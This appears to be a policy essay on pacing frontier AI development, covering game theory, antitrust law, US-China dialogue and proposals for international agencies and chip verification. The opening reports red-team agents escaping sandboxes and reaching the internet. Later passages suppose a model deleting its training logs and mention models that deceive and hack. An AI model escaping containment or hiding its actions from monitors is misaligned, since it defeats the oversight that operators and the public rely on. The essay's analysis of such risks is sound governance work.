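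During its September pause in training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

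Both companies announced these decisions as their own, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or any other board committee ordered them. Outsiders could verify little. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had not checked the repairs to OpenAI's monitoring system. METR's team did not start work at Anthropic until October. OpenAI disclosed its September pause within about five days, but it took three weeks to announce, on 23 October, that training had resumed. A rival that wanted to stop for as long as OpenAI did would have been relying on outdated information.

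These pauses gave the companies time to repair their security. The joint proposals are meant to go further and slow the growth of the models' capabilities until safety work catches up.

### Why a company may not slow down alone

Suppose two equally advanced companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. In this table of invented payoffs, the first number in each pair is A's payoff and the second is B's.

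| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Companies A and B would both rather slow down together than race each other. But if B slows, A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing, and if B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. A does better by racing in either case. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3 by slowing together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

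The result depends on how much a company gains from racing alone. Suppose the lone racer also fears an accident that would ruin it, so that racing alone is worth only 2.5. A would then prefer to slow down as long as it trusted B to do the same, and the two companies would mainly need a way to check on each other. Anthropic has claimed to be in roughly this position. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discusses an essay in which the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

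The result also assumes that nobody can punish a company for racing. With the original numbers, a fine worth more than 1 would make slowing the better choice whatever the other company did. Playing the game repeatedly can have a similar effect. If B responds to cheating by racing from then on, A gains 1 in the first round and loses 1 in every later round, which might deter a patient company. That threat would not deter a company that expects a short lead to let its AI build much better AI, because the later rounds may not matter.

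The longer a company pauses alone, the further it falls behind. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete doubles about every four months. If that trend continued, a rival that kept working through an 11-day pause would have models that could handle tasks about 6% longer than before. After a year, they could handle tasks eight times as long. This may be why companies have taken short pauses alone but not long ones. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called on all labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused.

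### The employees' letter and Amodei's three steps

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories, including Dario Amodei, Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist) and Shengjia Zhao (Meta's chief scientist). The 2024 letter had come from employees who wanted protection from their employers, but some employers also signed the 2026 statement, wanting help with a race that none of them could stop alone.

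Six weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that the time had come to slow down, because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned swarm of agents would do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

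Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so he believes that an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI have since done on different terms.
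2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours. Musk thought that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Under Musk's version, the public would see slower progress, but a company could still keep training and use the withheld model to build the next one, which is the process that worries Amodei most.

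Any limit on frontier development needs a measure. Training compute would be as imperfect a measure here as it is in laws that use it as a threshold. Tests of dangerous capabilities are closer to the risk, but a company could train its models to score just below the limit. Limiting the share of a developer's research done by its own AI would address Amodei's first worry directly, but an evaluator would need internal records and a good deal of judgement to estimate that share. Anyone can see the time between releases, but limiting it would not restrict internal models.

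Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that developers coordinate pauses when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the scheme. The model's developer would stop training and deploying it and pause similar models. Other developers would learn of the failure and pause their own similar models. Everyone would resume once the safeguards met a set standard, so the pace would depend on how quickly safety work succeeds rather than on a speed chosen in advance.

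If one company's failed test also stops rivals with similar models, someone would have to write the tests and decide which models count as similar. A company that is behind would lose little by reporting a failure, while the leader would have a strong reason to avoid finding one. An outside tester would therefore have to run the tests.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would make companies assess their risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also pace frontier development and set "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", in which AI would design its own successors without people. Amodei still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. A law would let the government set the pace and would bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement. It could also impose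 the fine included in the payoff table.

### How competition law treats a joint slowdown

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, so companies cannot defend them by explaining their motives. Agreements to limit output are usually treated this way, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement by competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

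Felstead's 2025 paper assesses four versions of the Alaga and Schuett scheme.

| Version | Antitrust risk | Effect on the incentive to race |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Small |
| Companies sign a contract to pause when any model fails | High, possibly illegal per se | Stronger, if the contract has penalties |
| Each company signs separately with the same auditor, whose findings trigger the pauses | Lower than for a direct contract, but still real | Similar to a direct contract |
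| A law requires the pause | None from obeying it | Strongest, because nobody can opt out |

To make a pause credible, companies would have to write down their commitments, notify one another of failures, allow checks and punish cheating. These steps would also give a plaintiff the evidence needed to prove an agreement. A vague understanding would be safer in court, but it would give each company less reason to believe that the others will stop.

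Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of engineering. The court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more willing to accept a defence based on catastrophic risks to people outside the transaction, but a company would have to spend years in litigation to find out, and would owe triple damages if it lost.

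European competition law could also apply. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement between AI developers would differ in that it would hold back a technology that might endanger the public, rather than one that would have protected it. But the case shows that an agreement about technical progress can be illegal even if it doesn't cover prices.

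Within about ten days of Amodei's September essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed the first American lawsuit, a proposed class action against the companies behind those products. They claim that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, and they trace the coordination back to the July letter. They accept that AI should slow down for safety, but object to companies arranging it privately. Their hardest task will be to prove an agreement, because courts generally require more than similar behaviour, and executives who praise the same essay have not necessarily agreed to anything.

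#### What government approval could change

The Justice Department can tell companies in advance, by letter, how it is likely to view a proposed arrangement. It can also issue general guidance with the Federal Trade Commission, and the two agencies have opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors. Neither a letter nor guidance would stop a customer or a state attorney general from suing.

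Congress could do more to protect joint pauses from antitrust liability. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research, and it can limit damages to a plaintiff's actual losses. But it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product, so a pause might get no protection. Felstead suggests a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific safety problem, if the process is transparent, limited in time and open to review. A draft bill from the Law Reform Institute would let companies share information about frontier risks and help each other address them. Companies could then warn a rival about a dangerous capability more easily, but the bill probably would not permit an agreement to stop training.

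A direct legal requirement to slow down would avoid the antitrust problem most cleanly, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its competitors. The suspension power in the FRONTIER Act would work this way for a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but it would not set the pace of development across the industry.

The companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start providing more assurance. He is right about embedded evaluators, which each company can admit on its own, but the same is not true of an enforceable joint limit.

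### The case against a slowdown

Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown in September and called the prospect of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". By November he was a little more cautious. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him calling the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements". He still opposed any "globalist regulation" that might stifle it.

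Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. The delay shows that a company will sometimes make a modest sacrifice on its own, as the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic also suggest. Companies may not need a pact if they can hold back their own dangerous models, but Meta chose how long to wait, and delaying a release is a smaller sacrifice than halting training for a long time.

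A slowdown would also delay whatever good AI can do, as both Amodei and his opponents argue. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about AI, a delay of a year or two could lead to many deaths that AI would have prevented. His argument for pacing therefore depends on the extra time preventing something worse, and nobody can reliably estimate either the harm from delay or the harm it would prevent.

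The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would crush new companies and protect Anthropic. It also questions METR's independence, saying that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The connection would matter more if METR's judgement could stop Anthropic's competitors from training, though it doesn't show that METR's findings are wrong.

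People who favour regulation have similar doubts. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is winning that race and asks whether the industry should police itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

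In a post on X quoted by Fortune (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies. The effect of such proposals on competition would depend on their design. Limiting the pace of development only for the leading companies would give smaller ones a chance to catch up. Requiring expensive audits of every company, or letting the current leaders write the tests, would make catching up harder.

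The argument about national leadership is harder to answer by changing the proposal's design. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the United States could lose its lead. Amodei shares this concern and wants to keep export controls on chips while pursuing safety talks with China. He and Trump disagree mainly about whether the American lead is large enough to give up part of it for safety.

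### The US–China dialogue

The payoff table also applies to states, with the added difficulty that no court can fine them. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed on a channel for AI incidents. Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

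Shortly before he travelled to Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American aims for an AI dialogue with China, none of which was a limit on training. He wanted the two countries to avoid misunderstandings, warn each other promptly about serious incidents and share methods for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted them to keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik.

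Bessent had said that the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November, which may count as the November exchange, but no public report describes a separate session of the dialogue. In the Chinese account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Bessent later told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, so it would be hard to hold either side to it.

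The two governments were also in dispute over access to computing power. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures. Chinese state media had already treated Amodei's plan as part of this rivalry. China Daily wrote that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". The order of Amodei's steps does create a real problem, because China has little reason to accept a joint limit in the third step if it believes the second will lock in an American lead.

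China's government could probably impose a slowdown at home more easily than the American government. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if a service they offer to the public could influence opinion or mobilise people. Officials can order a company to suspend a service that breaks the rules. But the rules mainly control the content chatbots produce for the public, and they exclude AI that a company researches or develops without offering it to the public in mainland China. Like most American law, they would therefore not cover the hypothetical model that deleted its logs during training. Beijing can also pressure developers informally, but Washington could not easily tell whether it had done so.

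The incident channel would help with the smaller problem of officials mistaking accidents for attacks. If Chinese AI agents broke into an American company, for example, a quick warning could prevent that mistake. The channel would not show either government how fast the other's laboratories were developing AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

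## Proposals for an international AI agency

The incident channel between the United States and China gives neither government a right to inspect the other's laboratories. An international agency might do some of these inspections. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, counts 49 proposals for new AI institutions, from panels of scientists to bodies that would enforce limits. The designers of such an institution have to decide whether it should deal with companies directly or only with the states that regulate them.

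### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states. National regulators would supervise companies, and the IAIO would check that each state had adopted minimum standards in law and could enforce them. This is jurisdictional certification. In the authors' sketch, a state has to license three things:

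- models trained with more than a set number of operations, for example 10^24
- companies that use more than a set amount of computing power for training
- data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 specialised chips

The two example thresholds are consistent with each other. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in training, a thousand of them take about 29 days to reach 10^24 operations. Because 10^24 is a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws, the 2023 thresholds would now cover many models well behind the frontier. The authors expected regulators to adjust them.

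Suppose the hypothetical developer whose model deleted its log entries operates in a certified state. Before training starts, the developer tells the national regulator which data, methods and hardware it will use, and either the developer or an outside evaluator assesses the risks. The data centre may not rent chips to the developer unless both the developer and the project have licences. The regulator can then check that the training run uses the declared hardware.

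Two months later the monitor raises its alert. The licence conditions that Trager and colleagues list do not include reporting such an alert, though a state could add that duty. The regulator could suspend the licence if it found out and national law allowed it. The IAIO could not suspend the licence, but at its next audit it would ask whether the regulator had the staff and legal powers to act and whether it had used them.

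If a state failed to supervise its AI developers adequately, the IAIO could withdraw its certificate. Other states would refuse products that relied on AI from that state, and might stop selling it chips. By then the training run at issue would be long over, and the penalty would fall on every AI company in the country, including careful ones. Certification is therefore a way to make governments supervise their developers, but it is of little use for stopping a particular run.

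*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) distinguishes a basic version of the trade penalty from a strong one. In the basic version, each participating state chooses whether to restrict trade, and each would prefer that others bear the cost. In the strong version, a state must write the restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. The bans then apply by default, and a government that wants to keep trading with an offender has to change its law and risk losing its own certificate. But Trager and colleagues warn that if one very large market left the scheme, the others might well fall back on the basic version.

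States that cannot afford an expert regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies. This might also make the states' assurances more believable. Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), compared his inspectors to a lift company, whose certificate people trust more than one from the building's owner.

### Lessons from aviation, shipping and money laundering

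Trager and colleagues borrow the idea from three existing bodies.

| Body | What it audits | What a failing state risks |
|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | How well a state oversees its airlines, airports and air traffic | Other countries can ban its airlines |
| International Maritime Organization (IMO) | Whether a state applies the shipping rules | Foreign ports can turn away, inspect or detain its ships |
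| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | A state's laws against money laundering, and how well they work in practice | A place on a public "grey" or "black" list, which makes banks wary |

National authorities impose the penalties in all three cases. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, checks whether other countries meet ICAO's standards and can bar the airlines of those that don't. The bodies also help states improve. After a 2016 audit found a safety problem in Kyrgyzstan, experts from four countries went there to train officials.

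The results of ICAO and the FATF are encouraging but hard to interpret. Civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, with several thousand times as many passengers. Aircraft and navigation also improved greatly in that time, so ICAO explains only part of the improvement in safety. The share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but nobody can reliably measure whether money laundering fell.

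The penalty is harder to apply to AI than to aviation. An aircraft has to land where officials can see it, but people can use a foreign model over the internet, and a car designed with the model's help may show no trace of it. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than goods and that export controls would have to develop further.

The larger difficulty is political. The United States would probably fail the proposed standard today, because it has no national licences for frontier models. Certified states would then have to ban American AI, including software that many of their own government offices use, so the threat of a ban would be least believable against the country where most frontier developers are based.

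Trager, Kreps and Harack explain in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that the scheme also leaves out AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes. They expect such systems to need separate rules. A government could therefore remove a frontier project from the IAIO's standards by taking it over for its armed forces.

### Other designs

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible institutions with different functions. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor companies and data centres. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), would deny advanced chips to states that did not meet the agency's standards. He also explores a partnership in which the United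 States, its allies and companies would train frontier models together.

The strictest design is a draft agreement that the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, published in 2025. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. MIRI believes that such AI would probably cause human extinction if built with current methods.

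| Design | What it could require of a company | What it could require of a state |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues: Commission on Frontier AI | Nothing, as it would rely on available evidence | Nothing beyond support for its experts |
| Ho and colleagues: Advanced AI Governance Organization | To meet safety standards, through national law, and perhaps accept inspection | To adopt the standards and perhaps accept monitoring |
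| Ho and colleagues: Frontier AI Collaborative | Nothing, though it could buy access to models or fund new ones | Possibly to join a safety regime in return for access |
| Ho and colleagues: AI Safety Project | Access to models, by agreement | Money and computing power, by agreement |
| Belfield: agency and chip agreement | Risk assessments before training, usage reports and eventually inspections | To regulate its developers and track its chips, or lose access to new ones |
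| Belfield: allied partnership | Eventually, to move frontier training into the joint project | To share the costs and secure the sites |
| MIRI: draft agreement | To stop large training runs and some research | To enforce the limits and let others verify them |

Belfield's agreement would have more immediate leverage than a threat to ban AI products, because developers need a constant supply of new chips and only a few allied countries make the most advanced ones. He estimates that fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips would fall under the agreement, so ordinary electronics would be unaffected. But a state that lost access would keep the chips it already had, so the agreement could make the next generation of models hard to train yet fail to stop a training run that had already begun.

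MIRI's draft would ban training that uses more than 10^24 operations, the threshold at which Trager and colleagues suggested requiring a licence. Belfield estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25, or about twenty times the limit. Groups of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to move to monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so this rule seems excessively cautious unless better methods reduce the number of operations needed. The draft would therefore also prohibit research that could lead to superintelligence or make violations harder to detect.

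That last rule, on research, would burden a free society more than any limit on chips. Inspectors can count chips, but to police research they would have to judge what scientists are working on, and much of that work also improves useful AI. The draft acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

### How inspectors could verify computing

The number of operations in a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by their useful speed and the time they run. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 chips reach 10^26 operations in 29 days, while 1,000 chips would need almost eight years. An inspector who knows where the large groups of chips are and how busy they are can therefore tell whether the declared size of a training run is about right.

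Belfield would begin with a register that records every advanced chip from factory to disposal. He thinks reports from six companies could be enough to start one: Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Inspectors could then visit data centres and check a random sample of the chips that should be there. If one in ten was missing, a sample of 44 would give them a 99% chance of noticing. If only one in a hundred was missing, they would need to check 459 for the same chance.

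Inspectors could do some checks remotely. To test where a chip is, a nearby server sends it a coded question and times the answer. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Delaying the answer can only make the chip seem farther away. To test whether a chip is free, the inspector gives it a task at random. A late answer may mean that the chip is busy with an undeclared training run. The inspector learns nothing about the content of the company's work, which protects trade secrets.

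This privacy also means inspectors would see that the hypothetical run was under way and how large it was, but not that the model was deleting its logs. Someone inside the company, such as an embedded evaluator, would still have to examine the model's behaviour.

A random sample drawn from the register would miss chips that were never registered. A developer could also split a training run across several smaller data centres, each below the reporting threshold, although Trager and colleagues propose requiring cloud providers to report customers who seem to be training frontier models. Running a stolen model also takes far less computing power than training it did.

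More efficient algorithms are probably the most serious problem for proposals based on computing power. Ho and colleagues cite estimates suggesting that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that continued, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 10^24 in four years, and a fixed threshold would no longer cover it. Belfield accepts that his plan would be much less attractive if efficient algorithms or widely distributed training made large data centres unnecessary.

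### The nuclear analogy

Belfield compares training a model to enriching uranium, since both use expensive, visible equipment to turn a scarce input into something dangerous. He argues that AI is easier to control in one respect. Each sensitive nuclear item has between 6 and 59 suppliers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies able to perform them. His proposed agency would also copy the IAEA's dual task of spreading a technology's benefits and guarding against its misuse.

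Critics of the comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) say that governments agreed about nuclear danger when it began work in 1957, but do not agree about AI. Belfield answers that leading states already treat frontier models as a possible security threat, and that more testing will produce better evidence. Others object that AI is intangible software. He replies that data centres are physical, which is true but applies mainly to training, since a spy can copy a finished model but not a bomb.

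The IAEA's record gives mixed support for using it as a model for an AI agency. Most UN members belong to it, and Belfield cites assessments that it has been good at detecting violations. But the NPT requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. A similar exemption for AI would cover the United States and China, the states an AI agency would most need to inspect. The IAEA also refers serious violations to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto. Trager and colleagues think this process would be too political and too slow for AI.

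### What exists now

None of the international bodies now working on AI can order a company to stop training a model.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel resembles the Commission that Ho and colleagues proposed, and it cannot demand a company's records. Some researchers doubt that this model suits AI. *International AI Institutions* cites the argument that the UN's climate panel followed almost two decades of international assessments and had a more settled science to summarise.

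The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments and others exchange views but which cannot bind its participants. The General Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027.

Ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul in 2024 to form a network of their national AI institutes. China is not a member. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare methods and test models together. Membership does not give them a right to access models, so access still depends on the law, as in the EU, or on the developer's consent, as in the United States and Britain.

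The network grew out of a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. In Seoul, governments planned to propose thresholds for severe risk before the next summit, but they did not agree on any at the Paris summit in February 2025, where the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 produced another voluntary declaration. Belfield hoped that summit agreements would gradually become standards like the IAEA's, but so far they haven't.

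The sixteen companies that made safety commitments in Seoul were more specific than the governments. Anthropic, one of the sixteen, has since dropped its own pledge to pause. No summit body had the authority to rule on whether this was consistent with the Seoul commitments.

### Objections and replies

#### Sovereignty

States dislike giving outsiders authority over their security. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an early proposal for an international AI organisation, predicted the most resistance over weapons and some uses of data. It proposed starting with a forum for debate and adding powers as support grew. Trager and colleagues would instead leave enforcement with national authorities, and they argue that their scheme would not need a treaty. Both approaches make joining easier, but the United States voted against appointing the members of a UN panel that can only write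 reports. A body that could withdraw a certificate would face much stronger opposition.

#### Secrecy

An inspector who learns how a leading laboratory trains its models could pass the information to a rival. Less advanced states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets in this way. Trager and colleagues propose placing national regulators between the IAIO and the most advanced companies, so that the IAIO would never need to enter them. But the IAIO would still need technical knowledge to write good standards, and states might withhold it. For example, a state that knew of a method ten times more efficient might refuse to explain why a threshold should be lowered. Trager and colleagues suggest briefing a few trusted officials privately, as the IAEA has done with intelligence, but admit that this would solve only part of the problem.

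The inspectors Belfield proposes would check randomly chosen chips for tampering rather than read a company's code. Even so, concerns about commercial secrecy have blocked inspections before. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a plan to verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons, and that treaty still has no inspectors.

#### Speed

International standards usually take years, while developers release new models every few months. Ho and colleagues suggest starting with a small group of leading states and relying on faster expert bodies. Trager and colleagues point out that 52 governments negotiated the convention that created ICAO in about a month in 1944. They wanted a global summit to lead to an agreed design for the IAIO within six months, but three years after the Bletchley summit, governments have not agreed on one.

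Belfield expects the institutions he proposes to take years or decades to establish. The IAEA took thirteen years to adopt its model agreement on inspections. That pace may be realistic, but it would be too slow to help against the swarm of AI agents that Dario Amodei fears could arrive within a year.

#### Concentrated power

Belfield concedes that critics could say his chip agreement unfairly divides states into those allowed to have a dangerous technology and those that are not. He replies that the United States already restricts chip exports, and that the agreement would at least give excluded countries a way to regain access. This is a fair defence when the agreement is compared with today's controls, but a handful of allied states would still decide who qualifies. Another of his options, chips that stop working without regular electronic approval, would give whoever issued that approval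 enormous power over other countries' economies.

His allied partnership would concentrate power further by putting frontier training in one project. He argues that this could be safer and more legitimate than separate projects run by large companies or single governments. The partnership would end the race among its members. But the states supposed to check the project would also own it, and China would probably have more reason to race against it.

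Trager and colleagues would put states without frontier developers on the IAIO's board, along with technical experts and civil society groups. They also consider reserving places for the most advanced states, as the IAEA does, because those states might otherwise not join. Reserved places would, however, let the countries with the most to lose from strict standards help write them.

### Relying on domestic law with effects abroad

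Instead of creating a new agency, governments could use their existing power over their own markets and exports. *International AI Institutions* treats this as a separate approach to global governance. American export controls on chips already influence where companies can train large models, and the EU's rules apply to foreign developers that sell there. Privacy law provides some evidence that this approach can work, since Trager and colleagues credit the EU's data protection regulation with influencing company policies or government rules in at least 120 countries.

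This approach is much faster because one government can act without waiting for the others. It also avoids sharing secrets with an international staff. But it works only for states with something that others need. A threat by Kenya to close its market would not change how a Californian company trains its models, although Kenyan hospitals may be as exposed to a cyberattack as American ones. Large markets can also make conflicting demands on the same developer.

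In Trager and colleagues' design, the IAIO would depend on national import and export rules, so domestic law and an international agency are not really alternatives. A few large markets could start by accepting the same standard and letting a common auditor check all their regulators. A state acting alone does not have to accept that outside review.
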